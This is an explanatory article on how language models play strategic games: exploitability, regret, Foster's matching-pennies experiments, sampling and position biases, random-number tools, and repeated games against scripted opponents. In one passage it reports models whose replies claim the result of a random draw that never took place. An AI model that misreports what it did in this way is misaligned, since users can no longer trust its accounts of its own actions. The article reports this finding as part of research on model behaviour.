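# How large language models fail in strategic games: weak planning and exploitable biases

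## Games, equilibrium and what makes a player exploitable

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) gave Gemma 4 31B, a language model from Google, a simple two-choice game. In one reply, the model worked out that it should flip a coin, wrote "But since I have to pick one", and picked the action with the biggest possible prize. On 65 of the 72 versions of the question, it picked that action in all 40 fresh attempts, so an opponent who had watched a few could have predicted the next and profited.

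Large language models (LLMs) are programs that learn from large amounts of text to generate text. Companies and researchers increasingly use them as agents that negotiate, bid, set prices or play against others. An LLM agent reads about a situation in text, chooses actions and sees their results. Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide, and it provides the terms for judging an agent's choices. Small games are especially useful because the correct play is known exactly, so researchers can measure how far a model departs from it and how much payoff it loses as a result.

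### The parts of a game

A game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and payoffs, which are numbers that measure how good each outcome is for each player. In rock-paper-scissors, two players choose at the same time. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper, and paper beats rock. If the winner gets 1 point, the loser gets −1, and both get 0 for a tie, the two payoffs always add up to zero. This makes the game zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses. Many games are not zero-sum. Two firms negotiating a contract can both gain from a deal, or both end up with nothing.

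If two strangers play rock-paper-scissors once, the game is one-shot. If they play a hundred times and remember what happened, the game is repeated, and each can start to work out the other's habits. Inferring another player's strategy or hidden information from past actions is called opponent modelling. LLMs can be good at it. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026), which tested LLMs including Google's Gemini, reports that leading LLMs modelled their opponents in more sophisticated ways than people did in repeated rock-paper-scissors. But a player that models its opponents well can still be predictable itself.

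Poker adds hidden information, since each player holds cards that the others cannot see. A good player estimates what the others hold and revises that estimate, called a belief, as the betting goes on.

A strategy is a full plan for the game. In rock-paper-scissors, "always throw rock" is a strategy, and so is "throw each option with probability one third", which is a mixed strategy because the player picks actions at random with set probabilities. The best response to a strategy is the one that earns the most against it, so the best response to always-rock is always-paper. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

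In rock-paper-scissors, only when both players throw each option a third of the time can neither gain by changing strategy. If one player favours rock, the opponent does better by favouring paper, which gives the first player a reason to favour scissors, and so on. Against a player who mixes evenly, any strategy wins a third of its rounds, ties a third and loses a third, for an average score of 0.

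In a mixed equilibrium, a player's probabilities leave the *opponent* with nothing to gain by changing strategy. They therefore depend on the opponent's payoffs, not the player's own. Foster's coin-flip game, asymmetric matching pennies, relies on this unintuitive fact.

*OpenSpiel* (2019), the paper behind a software library for research on games, explains that equilibrium play secures the best possible worst case in two-player zero-sum games. No opponent, however well informed, can push the player's average below a fixed level, which is 0 in rock-paper-scissors. But equilibrium play can miss potential gains, because a player who chooses each move at random a third of the time still averages 0 against an opponent who always plays rock. The guarantee also no longer holds when there are more than two players or the payoffs don't sum to zero. Such games can have several equilibria, and a player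 who follows one while everybody else follows another may do badly, so equilibrium is a limited guide to bargaining or markets.

### Exploitability

Take a player who throws rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. (The same character, under the name "Rock Biased", is in the pool of test players in *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026).) An opponent who always throws paper beats the rocks, ties with the papers and loses to the scissors:

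0.50 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.25 points a round

Against this player, always playing rock would earn 0 points a round on average and always playing scissors would earn −0.25, so always playing paper is the best response. Mixing the three throws cannot do better, because a mixture earns a weighted average of what each throw earns. Against paper, the biased player loses an average of 0.25 points a round, or about 25 points in a hundred rounds, even though no single throw looks wrong by itself.

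Exploitability is how much a best-responding opponent gains from a player's departure from equilibrium. For one player's strategy σ₁ in a two-player zero-sum game, *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) gives the formula

e(σ₁) = b₂(σ₁) − v₂*

where b₂(σ₁) is the payoff that player 2 gets from a best response to σ₁, and v₂* is what player 2 would average in equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors v₂* is 0, so the rock-biased player's exploitability is 0.25. Throwing thirds scores 0. Always-rock scores 1, the most the game allows.

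Researchers also quote exploitability for a *pair* of strategies. They then ask how much each player could gain by switching while the other stands still, and *OpenSpiel* averages the two gains. In a zero-sum game the current payoffs cancel out and leave

e(σ₁, σ₂) = [b₁(σ₂) + b₂(σ₁)] / 2

which is half the sum of the two players' separate exploitabilities. It is zero only when the pair is in equilibrium. When it is high, though, it does not identify the weak player. Put the rock-biased player against always-paper. The paper player has nothing to gain by switching, while the biased player could change to always-scissors and go from −0.25 to 1, a gain of 1.25, so the pair scores 0.625. Most of that comes from the player who is currently winning, because always-paper is a dreadful strategy against anyone who notices it. For judging a single LLM, the one-player formula is the one to want.

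Conventions also differ between papers. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) adds the two gains without halving them, so the same pair would score 1.25.

In a repeated game, a player can make each move at its equilibrium frequency and still be exploitable if the order of the moves is predictable. Someone who cycles through rock, paper and scissors throws each a third of the time, but an opponent who spots the cycle can win every round from then on. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025), in which six LLMs played 50 rounds against each other and against themselves, therefore tracks how often a model makes each throw and also whether it repeats its last throw, switches to the throw that beats it, or switches to the one that loses to it.

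### Regret, and two kinds of mistake

Exploitability concerns the worst opponent a player could meet. Regret concerns the opponents the player did meet. It is the gap between what a player earned over many rounds and what the best single fixed action would have earned against the same opposing moves:

R = max over a of Σ u(a, bₜ) − Σ u(aₜ, bₜ)

Here aₜ and bₜ are the player's and the opponent's actions in round t, u is the player's payoff, and the sums run over all rounds. (*Distributed No-Regret Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls this external regret, to distinguish it from a stricter version.) If the rock-biased player loses 25 points over 100 rounds to an opponent who always plays paper, then the regret is 125, because always playing scissors would have won 100 points. Against an opponent who plays each move with probability one third, the same player's regret per round shrinks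 towards zero as the number of rounds grows, even though the bias is unchanged.

*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) reported one of the more favourable early results. The regret of models of that time, including OpenAI's GPT-4, mostly grew more slowly than the number of rounds, even in randomly generated games with three and four players. GPT-4's regret was occasionally negative, which can happen when a player who varies their actions does better than they would have by repeating any single action. A player whose regret stayed low against *every* possible opponent would be safe on average in a zero-sum game, but an experiment can test only some of those opponents.

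*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of mistake to explain what its poker test can detect. An expected-value mistake is an action that loses value even against an opponent playing the equilibrium. A frequency mistake is playing an acceptable action too often or too rarely, which loses nothing until an opponent notices and exploits it. Rock-paper-scissors allows only frequency mistakes, because every throw averages 0 against an opponent who plays each throw a third of the time. If the game had a fourth throw that lost to the other three, using it would be an expected-value mistake, because it would lose a point each time to an equilibrium player who wasn't trying to exploit anyone. Poker has many actions that lose value in this way.

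The distinction between expected-value mistakes and frequency mistakes determines which tests are informative. Provost and colleagues point out that the program in their benchmark punishes expected-value mistakes but not frequency mistakes, because it plays close to equilibrium and does not adjust to its opponent.

### Why a winner can be highly exploitable

A win rate averages a player's results over the opponents it faced, while exploitability measures the most it could lose on average to any possible opponent. A player can therefore have a good win rate and still be highly exploitable. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who always throws rock earns an average of 0.25 points a round against people who throw scissors half the time and rock and paper a quarter of the time each, but this strategy has the highest possible exploitability.

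The clearest cases of exploitable play come from specialised game programs that are not LLMs. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) examined leading competition programs, including the ones that placed second and third that year, and found them more exploitable than a player who folds every hand. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents that won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. Those opponents won by luring KataGo into blunders, not by playing Go well. In *VGC-Bench* (2025), an agent for competitive Pokémon won matches against a player who had qualified for the world championships, yet opponents trained to exploit the benchmark's four top-rated agents eventually won about 100% of the time.

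*Game of Thoughts* (Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) used Llama-2-70B, an old Meta model, to build strategies for Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players divide troops among battlefields and whoever takes more fields wins. One method had the model repeatedly respond to its own previous strategy. This method earned the highest payoffs but was also the most exploitable, because its strategies cycled, each beating the last but often losing to the one before that. Simply asking the model for a move produced nearly random play, which had low exploitability but poor payoffs, so low exploitability alone does not show skill.

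### How a language model plays

A model only generates text, so the code around it has to run the game. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code the harness. It builds the prompt, reads the answer, carries out the move and keeps track of the state of play. The prompt in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) is typical. It names two actions, A and B, lists the points each player gets for each of the four combinations, recounts the earlier rounds one by one with the model's payoffs, and asks for a single letter. In a set-up like this, the model's only memory of the game is the prompt.

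A language model produces its answer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model assigns probabilities to its whole vocabulary and the software draws one. A temperature below one favours the most likely tokens, a temperature above one spreads the probability out, and at zero the software always picks the most likely token. Many models also have a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate reasoning before answering. Foster's models answered with a single token when this mode was off, and generated many tokens of reasoning before choosing when it was on.

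A program that samples its output doesn't automatically play a mixed strategy. If a model puts 99% of its probability on one letter, sampling returns that letter almost every time. Raising the temperature evens out the probabilities, which in a two-action game moves them towards one half, and that helps only if the equilibrium is one half.

Researchers infer the strategy a model is effectively playing by giving it the same prompt many times in separate conversations and counting its answers. Foster also rotated the actions' letter labels and their order in the prompt to detect position and label bias, which is a tendency to choose an action because of where it is listed or what it is called. Any result therefore applies to the combination of model, prompt and settings. Providers of commercial models do not disclose all of these settings and return only summaries of the reasoning.

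### What researchers measure

| Measure | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from equilibrium | Compare the model's action frequencies with the equilibrium probabilities | What the departure costs, and any pattern in the order of moves |
| Payoff against fixed opponents | Add up the score against scripted players or a near-equilibrium program | Weaknesses that those particular opponents do not attack |
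| Best-response gain | Hold the model's play fixed and find, or train, an opponent that beats it | Exploits that the search fails to find |
| Tournament ratings | Convert wins and losses among many players into one number | Opponents outside the pool |

Distance from equilibrium can also mislead when results are pooled. If a model always picks whichever action is listed first, and the researcher lists each action first half the time, the pooled choices split exactly 50–50, even though the order predicts every choice.

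Fixed opponents are easy to run and give repeatable tests, but an agent can come to fit their quirks. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) faced this risk when they used LLMs to write game-playing programs in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, and they addressed it by making each champion the opponent for the next generation. Ratings also depend on which agents are in the pool, and *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the ratings of unchanged agents could vary significantly when others joined or left.

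Best-response gain is the measure closest to exploitability itself. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) explains that once one player's strategy is fixed, the game becomes an ordinary learning problem for the other, so standard training methods can search for a best response. The gain they find is a lower bound, since a better exploiter may exist. A game with two actions requires no training. Foster randomly split each prompt's replies into two halves, used one half to choose the opponent's best action and scored that action on the other half, to avoid mistaking a chance pattern in the sample for a weakness.

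### Strategic brittleness

Strategic brittleness is play that looks competent in ordinary conditions but fails when the opponent, the wording, the payoffs or the length of the game changes. Wording is the easiest of these to isolate. *Same Game, Different Story* (Gharagozlou, 2026) defines strategic robustness as choosing actions with the same frequencies when the language changes and the payoffs do not. Its reanalysis of earlier data on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 found that the models cooperated about 31 percentage points more often when four social dilemmas were presented as sharing between friends rather than as business. Those models are several generations old, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current ones. The length of the game can matter too. Sobotka and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B formed less coherent estimates of their opponents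 as play went on, and warn that short tests can hide failures that come late.

Brittle play can come from poor planning or from an exploitable bias. Poor planning means failing to work out a good action or carry it through, as when a model misreads its cards, loses track of what the opponent probably holds, or does not look far enough ahead. It tends to produce expected-value mistakes, which lose value against almost any opponent. An exploitable bias is a regular tendency that an observant opponent can learn, such as favouring one letter or playing rock too often, and it mostly produces frequency mistakes. Changing the opponent helps to tell the two apart. A model that plans badly loses to a fixed near-equilibrium program, while one that is only predictable breaks even against that program and starts losing when the opponent adapts. A bias can also cause expected-value mistakes, since a habit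 of choosing the first option listed leads to one whenever that option is bad.

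## Single-choice experiments: can models play unpredictably?

The simplest tests of whether a model randomises its actions use one-shot games. Vidler and Walsh (2025), in *Playing games with Large language models*, tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on rock-paper-scissors. Two copies of the model played 100 one-shot games under each of seven prompts. They chose rock 61% to 90% of the time, with the highest share when the prompt was to choose randomly. Adding that randomising was the optimal strategy still left the share at 87%. Against a player who chooses rock 90% of the time, paper 7% and scissors 4%, always playing paper earns about 0.86 points a round, out of a possible 1.

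*Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games* (Silva, 2024) found that a model can state the right strategy but fail to play it. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ. Mistral v0.3, a small open model, correctly answered that both players should choose heads half the time. Over 1,000 trials it chose heads 78% of the time, and 82% when the prompt told it to play the equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors it threw rock 52% of the time, scissors 48% and paper never, so an opponent who always threw rock would never have lost and would have averaged 0.48 points per round. When the model was told to play the equilibrium, its bias shifted to scissors, which it threw in 75% of trials, and the same opponent would have averaged 0.56.

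A player can fail to play a mixed strategy correctly by choosing the wrong probabilities, or by choosing the right ones and not carrying them out. Standard matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors don't separate these failures well, because a model can remember that the equilibrium is to play each option with equal probability. Foster tested the two steps separately.

### Asymmetric matching pennies

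Foster's game has two players, Row and Column. Row wants their choices to match, and Column wants them to differ. Each cell gives Row's prize first and Column's second. The base prize is u dollars, and k multiplies only one of Row's prizes.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | ku, u | u, 2u |
| Row plays Bottom | u, 2u | 2u, u |

Suppose Row plays Top with probability p. Column then earns the following on average:

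Left: pu + (1 − p)2u = (2 − p)u

Right: p2u + (1 − p)u = (1 + p)u

Column has no reason to favour either action only if both have the same expected payoff. This requires p = 1/2 and gives Column 1.5u. The calculation doesn't involve the multiplier k, so Row should play Top half the time however large the prize.

Now suppose Column plays Left with probability q. Row's averages are:

Top: qku + (1 − q)u

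Bottom: qu + (1 − q)2u

These are equal when qk = 1, so Column should play Left with probability 1/k. As Row's largest payoff grows, Column has to play Left less often to keep Row indifferent. Raising k from 2 to 8 cuts Column's probability of Left from 1/2 to 1/8 but doesn't change Row's equilibrium strategy.

Most people do not play this way. In the original experiment, published in 2001 by the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, 96% of human subjects in Row's position chose Top when the prize was high.

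Foster gave the game to six models. Google's Gemma 4 31B, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning are open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash are commercial models. The prompt described a one-time choice against "another participant" and listed both players' prizes for every outcome. It did not mention equilibrium or randomising. Foster set k to 2, 4 and 8, set the base prize to $10, $100 and $1,000, and had every model play both roles. Each game came in 12 versions, covering three pairs of letters as action names, both ways of assigning each pair to the actions, and both orders of listing the actions. For each role and value of k, each open-weight model gave 1,440 replies and each commercial model gave 360.

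### Following the bigger prize

With reasoning mode on, all six models did what people do. At k = 8 they chose Top as Row in 95% to 99.7% of their replies. If Row plays Top 95% of the time, a Column player who always chooses Right earns

0.95 × 2u + 0.05 × u = 1.95u

against 1.5u in equilibrium, a gain of 30%. Row's own loss is larger. It averages 1.05u against this opponent, compared with 1.875u in equilibrium. The gain and the loss differ because the game is not zero-sum when k is above 2.

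Reasoning made some models more predictable. At k = 8, Qwen3.8 chose Top in 65% of replies without reasoning and Nemotron in 55%, but both chose it in more than 96% with reasoning.

The models differed more from one another as Column. In equilibrium, Column plays Left 25% of the time at k = 4 and 12.5% at k = 8. Gemini never chose Left, Qwen3.8 chose it in about 2% of replies, and Nemotron chose it in 47% at both values of k. Haiku (19.4% and 16.7%) and Gemma 4 (16.2% and 14.7%) came closest to equilibrium, although Foster's statistical tests reject equilibrium play for both.

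Foster read 68 of the replies from games with k = 4 and k = 8 to find out how the models arrived at their choices. In all 16 of the Gemma 4 replies and all 12 of the Qwen3.8 replies, the model worked out the equilibrium correctly and then argued for a single action. In five of its six replies as Row, Qwen3.8 treated Column's two actions as equally likely, which makes Top the better choice. In five of its replies as Column, Gemma 4 assumed that the opponent would anticipate its choice, so that either action would earn $100. It then chose Left because that gave the two players more in total. In equilibrium, Column would have averaged $150.

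In ten replies, Haiku chose Right because it had the larger equilibrium probability, and in the other ten it chose Left, breaking the tie by joint earnings. The same prompt could lead to either argument because the model's reasoning text varies between runs. This made its choices as Column fairly unpredictable, even though it didn't try to randomise in any of the sampled replies.

Gemini's predictions about its opponent depended on its role. As Row, it usually predicted that Column would play Left often enough to make Top worthwhile. As Column, it predicted that Row would try for the big prize, so it chose Right. A Row player who expected Column to choose Right would choose Bottom. Gemini's training data also probably included descriptions of the experiment, since 42% of its Row replies at k = 4 and a $100 base prize mentioned Goeree or Holt. Any resemblance to human subjects may therefore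 come partly from memorized descriptions of how those subjects played.

Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, had already seen models derive a mixed strategy and then not follow it. In their version of matching pennies, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro switched abruptly from almost always choosing one action to almost always choosing the other as the payoffs changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 followed less regular patterns that were also wrong. Yang and Zhang then presented nearly the same game as a story about a start-up choosing between a luxury and an affordable product while a large rival tries to match its choice. The models became much less likely to look for an equilibrium and instead tried to outguess the rival. In one reply, Gemini 2.5 Pro argued that the start-up should choose the less profitable product because the rival would block the more profitable one, but a rival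 who anticipated this reasoning would match the start-up's choice and win.

### Fifty-fifty without mixing

At k = 2 the payoffs favour neither action, and with reasoning on, the models almost always chose whichever action the prompt listed first. Gemma 4 did so in all 1,440 replies, Nemotron in 1,438 and Qwen3.8 in 1,432, and each commercial model did so in at least 348 of 360. Every model chose Top as Row in about half of its replies, which is the equilibrium share, but only because Foster listed Top first in half of the prompts. A company that deploys an agent may well use a single prompt. If an opponent knew that this prompt listed Top first, they could always play Right and earn 2u instead of 1.5u.

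Listing order had much less influence on most of the reasoning models once the payoffs gave them a reason to prefer one action. The main exception was Nemotron, which as Column chose the first-listed action in 95.5% of its replies across all three values of k. Yang and Zhang's results also suggest that position matters mostly when the model has no other reason to prefer an option. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to choose between two words with equal probability, it favoured "sun" over "moon" and "human" over "alien", and mildly favoured whichever word was listed first. When they lowered the first word's probability to 49%, the model never chose it, whatever the word.

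The names of the actions also affect models' choices, especially without reasoning. When answering immediately, Nemotron chose an action 48 percentage points more often when it was labelled Z than when it was labelled W, and Qwen3.8 chose an action 29 points less often when it was labelled J than when it was labelled F. Sobotka and colleagues also found action-letter biases by examining models' internal activity. GPT-4o mini favoured rock because of its name rather than its position in the list. When Vidler and Walsh listed scissors first, the model still threw rock 80% of the time and scissors 7%.

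### Carrying out a given mix

Foster's second task has no opponent or prizes. The prompt tells the model to choose one letter with a stated probability and the other letter otherwise. With reasoning on, the models almost always chose the more likely letter, even when its probability was only two thirds. Across the eight unequal splits, a player following the instructions exactly would have picked the less likely letter about 166 times in 960 replies. Haiku and Gemini never picked it, and Luna picked it 6 times. Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 never picked it in 3,840 replies each.

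A keyword search found that 82% of Nemotron's replies and 65% of Gemma 4's contained phrases reporting the result of a random draw that never took place. Yet when the probabilities were unequal, Gemma 4 always chose the more likely letter.

The same failure appears in several older models:

- *Llama 3.* In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024), it answered heads in all 660 coin flips at temperatures from 0 to 1.
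- *Gemini 2.5 Pro and seven other models.* Yang and Zhang asked for "1" with various probabilities and found that the answers switched abruptly at one half. A request for "1" 49% of the time produced "0" almost every time.
- *GPT-4o.* Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked it to choose between two options with probabilities of 70% and 30%. It gave the first option in all 200 calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution instead, it answered 70% and 30%.

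Jang and colleagues also explain why raising the temperature does not solve the problem. A model gives every possible token a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. On some of their tasks, GPT-4o's scores for the top two options were so far apart that a 70–30 split would have needed a temperature near 17, but OpenAI allowed at most 2. Raising the temperature can also move play away from equilibrium. When Foster raised it for Gemma 4's immediate answers as Column at k = 8, the share of Left rose from 28.1% to 31.7%, while the equilibrium share is 12.5%.

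Part of the cause is the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Jang and colleagues tested OLMo-2, an open model whose developers released a copy from every stage of training. They measured the gap between the probabilities they asked for and the frequencies they got, on a scale from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. The gap was 0.24 for the raw model and grew at each later stage, reaching 0.44. More training on ordinary text and code did not have this effect on another model, Qwen2.5. Yang and Zhang suspect that training on questions with one correct answer discourages random answers. This is plausible, because a grader who sees one answer at a time cannot tell whether the model gives each answer at the right frequency.

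### Showing a model its past choices

A model that starts every conversation afresh has no record of how often it has chosen J. Foster therefore had the models make ten decisions in a row, with a list of their earlier choices in the prompt. When told to split their choices evenly, five of the six models now chose the named letter in 49% to 55% of decisions. They did this by alternating, switching letters between consecutive decisions 80% to 99% of the time, compared with 50% for a fair coin. An opponent could therefore have predicted most of their choices by betting against the last one. All 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, whereas a fair coin would produce that split in about 12 of 48.

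When the letters had unequal probabilities, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 kept each letter's count close to its expected share of the sequence. When the instruction gave a letter a probability of one third, Gemma 4 chose it exactly three times out of ten in 44 of 48 sequences. The commercial models kept choosing the more likely letter nearly every time. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) compares models' avoidance of repeats to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a roulette wheel is due for a black after three reds.

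Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *What Suppresses Nash Equilibrium Play in Large Language Models?*, show how much an opponent can gain when a model alternates between actions. They had older open models play 50 rounds of matching pennies against copies of themselves. At temperature zero, Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B each alternated in step with their copies, so one player won all 50 rounds even though both played heads exactly half the time. A model cannot randomise at temperature zero, but pairs of the larger models also alternated in step at 0.7. The smaller Llama-3-8B drifted towards a single action instead. In twelve randomly generated games that had only a mixed equilibrium, none of the four models they tested came close to playing it.

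### A random-number tool as a remedy

An outside source of randomness did not stop Mistral v0.3 from choosing the wrong probabilities. When Silva asked the model to make its choice in Python code, it wrote a correct fifty-fifty program for standard matching pennies. Silva then raised the opponent's prize for matching on heads from 1 to 7. The model should have played heads one time in five, but it wrote another fifty-fifty program. An opponent who always plays heads averages 3 points against that program, compared with 0.6 in equilibrium.

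Foster gave the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1 and let them decide whether and how to use it. In the task with prescribed probabilities, they nearly always used it, and used it correctly. Their average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3, about what chance alone would produce in samples of that size. In the game, the results were mixed. The table shows how often each model chose Top as Row at k = 8, where equilibrium is 50%, and how much a well-chosen opponent would gain, as a percentage of that opponent's equilibrium payoff. The gains are averages over both roles and all values of k, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

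| Model, with reasoning | Top at k = 8, no tool | Top at k = 8, with tool | Opponent's gain, no tool | Opponent's gain, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95.0% | 55.0% | 25.8% (20.1 to 31.4) | −1.5% (−7.3 to 4.3) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.5% | 58.3% | 23.6% (17.9 to 29.3) | 3.7% (−1.9 to 9.3) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9% | 78.1% | 15.9% (13.3 to 18.5) | 6.6% (4.0 to 9.2) |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.4% | 73.7% | 21.5% (20.2 to 22.8) | 3.9% (2.1 to 5.8) |
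| Gemma 4 31B | 99.7% | 99.0% | 24.1% (21.3 to 26.9) | 11.1% (8.9 to 13.3) |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 96.9% | 52.8% | 56.2% (53.4 to 59.0) | 13.7% (10.1 to 17.3) |

Foster concludes in the abstract that most models remain exploitable even with the tool, and four of the six intervals do lie wholly above zero. But the results are less gloomy than the abstract suggests, because the tool removed more than half of the opponent's gain for every model, and among the commercial models only Gemini still shows a clear weakness. Foster also calculated more cautious bounds on what an opponent who knew each model's exact probabilities could gain, and those exclude zero only for Gemma 4 and Nemotron. The intervals for Haiku and Luna are wide because Foster collected fewer replies from them, so small weaknesses could remain in those models too. Foster designed this analysis after reading the replies,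 which is a reason to replicate it.

Gemma 4 and Nemotron stayed exploitable for different reasons. Gemma 4 requested a number in 98% of its decisions at k = 2 but in only 7% at k = 4 and k = 8, so it mostly ignored the tool when the big prize was larger. Nemotron requested a number in 94% of its decisions at k = 4 and k = 8 but still mixed in the wrong proportions. As Column at k = 8, it chose Left 30.6% of the time, while the equilibrium rate is 12.5%. A Row player who always chooses Top against it averages about 3.14u instead of 1.875u, a gain of 68%, compared with an overall average of 13.7%.

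The tool therefore lets a model carry out a mixed strategy but doesn't help it choose one. Foster recommends that anyone who knows the right probabilities give them to the model along with the tool.

### No opponent and no second round

Foster calculated the gains from exploiting the models using their recorded replies. No one exploited them during the experiment, since the other participant did not exist and no money changed hands. This affects how bad the choices were, because always choosing Top is a mistake in how often a model picks each option, which need not lower its payoff unless the opponent can predict it.

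That is easier with a language model than with a person, because many users run the same model. When Foster compared pairs of replies to identical prompts, with reasoning on and no tool, the two replies agreed in at least 90% of cases for every model as Row, except for Gemini at k = 4. An opponent could therefore study one copy and use what it learned against another. It would need few observations, since Foster chose the opponent's action against the commercial models from only five replies to each prompt. But the prompt would have to be the same or very similar, and Foster did not test whether the biases carry over to different prompts.

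A single choice also gives a model no chance to notice that an opponent has learned to predict it. A model that favours Top in a one-time game might abandon it after losing three rounds in a row, or switch to an alternating pattern that is just as easy to beat.

The commercial models in the experiment were also the smaller ones in their makers' ranges. The best evidence on larger models comes from *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026), which ran a tournament of newly generated card games among twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. In 27 games with an exactly computed equilibrium, frontier models did as well against equilibrium play as the equilibrium strategy itself would, while weaker models lost to it. Good results against equilibrium play rule out expected-value mistakes but not frequency mistakes, so they do not show that the larger models mix their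 actions.

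## Repeated games against scripted opponents

Over many rounds, a model can adjust to the other player's behavior. Researchers often test how well it does this by having it play a scripted opponent, a short program that follows the same rule throughout. Because they know the rule, they can calculate what a best response would have earned and compare it with the model's score.

Many of the scripts come from research on the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Grim trigger cooperates until the opponent defects, then defects for the rest of the game.

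### GPT-4's grudges and its failure to take turns

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2 70B, which all date from 2023 or earlier. The models played two-player games with two actions per player, drawn from six families. Each model played every other model and itself for ten rounds per game, for a total of 1,224 games.

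Each model's score is the points it earned divided by the most it could have earned if both players had acted in its favour. GPT-4 had the highest overall score, 0.854, and Llama 2 had the lowest, 0.697. GPT-4 scored 0.992 in games where one outcome suits both players, 0.871 in the Prisoner's Dilemma family and 0.763 in games where neither player can get their ideal result. A model can score below 1 without making a mistake, because reaching the maximum often requires a generous opponent.

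Akata and colleagues then looked closely at two games, adding scripted opponents. Their Prisoner's Dilemma had these payoffs, with the model's points first:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Model cooperates | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| Model defects | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

One script defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in every round after that. It did the same when the researchers reordered or relabelled the options, changed the cover story or lengthened the game.

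This retaliation raised GPT-4's score, even though it looks like a flaw. GPT-4 earned nothing in the first round and 10 points in each of the other nine, for a total of 90. If it had cooperated in those nine rounds, it would have earned 72, and the script's total would have risen from 10 to 82. The retaliation therefore lowered the pair's combined score. Against an opponent who answers defection with defection, the same habit would leave both players with 5 points a round instead of 8.

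GPT-4 did not exploit a script that always cooperated. It cooperated for all ten rounds and earned 80 points, when it could have earned 100 by defecting. Its behaviour depended on what the researchers told it. When they told it that the other player would defect once and then cooperate, GPT-4 defected throughout, which is the best response. When they mentioned that players sometimes make mistakes, it started cooperating again after a defection.

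The other game was the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to choose the same activity but prefer different ones. If both choose the model's favourite, the model gets 10 points and the other player 7. If both choose the other player's favourite, these payoffs swap, and if they choose differently, both get nothing. People often solve this by taking turns, so the researchers wrote a script that alternated between the two options. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, so it matched the script in half the rounds and earned 50 points. It would have earned 85 by alternating with the script.

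When Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the script's next move, it predicted the alternation correctly from round 5 onwards. When it observed the same game between two other players, it did so from round 3. GPT-4 showed a belief-action gap, meaning that it failed to choose the action its own predictions implied was best.

GPT-4 did better when prompted to predict the other player's move before choosing its own. It alternated from round 5 and matched the script in 80% of rounds, which works out to 71 points. In an experiment with 195 people, the same prompt raised participants' average score in the Battle of the Sexes by about 0.7 points a round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it made joint cooperation slightly more common but didn't significantly change participants' scores.

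### Retaliation and forgiveness in later models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, most lasting ten rounds. The scripted opponents included tit-for-tat, grim trigger and programs that always cooperated or always defected. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated just after the opponent cooperated and just after it defected, pooled across ten cooperation games.

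| Model | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

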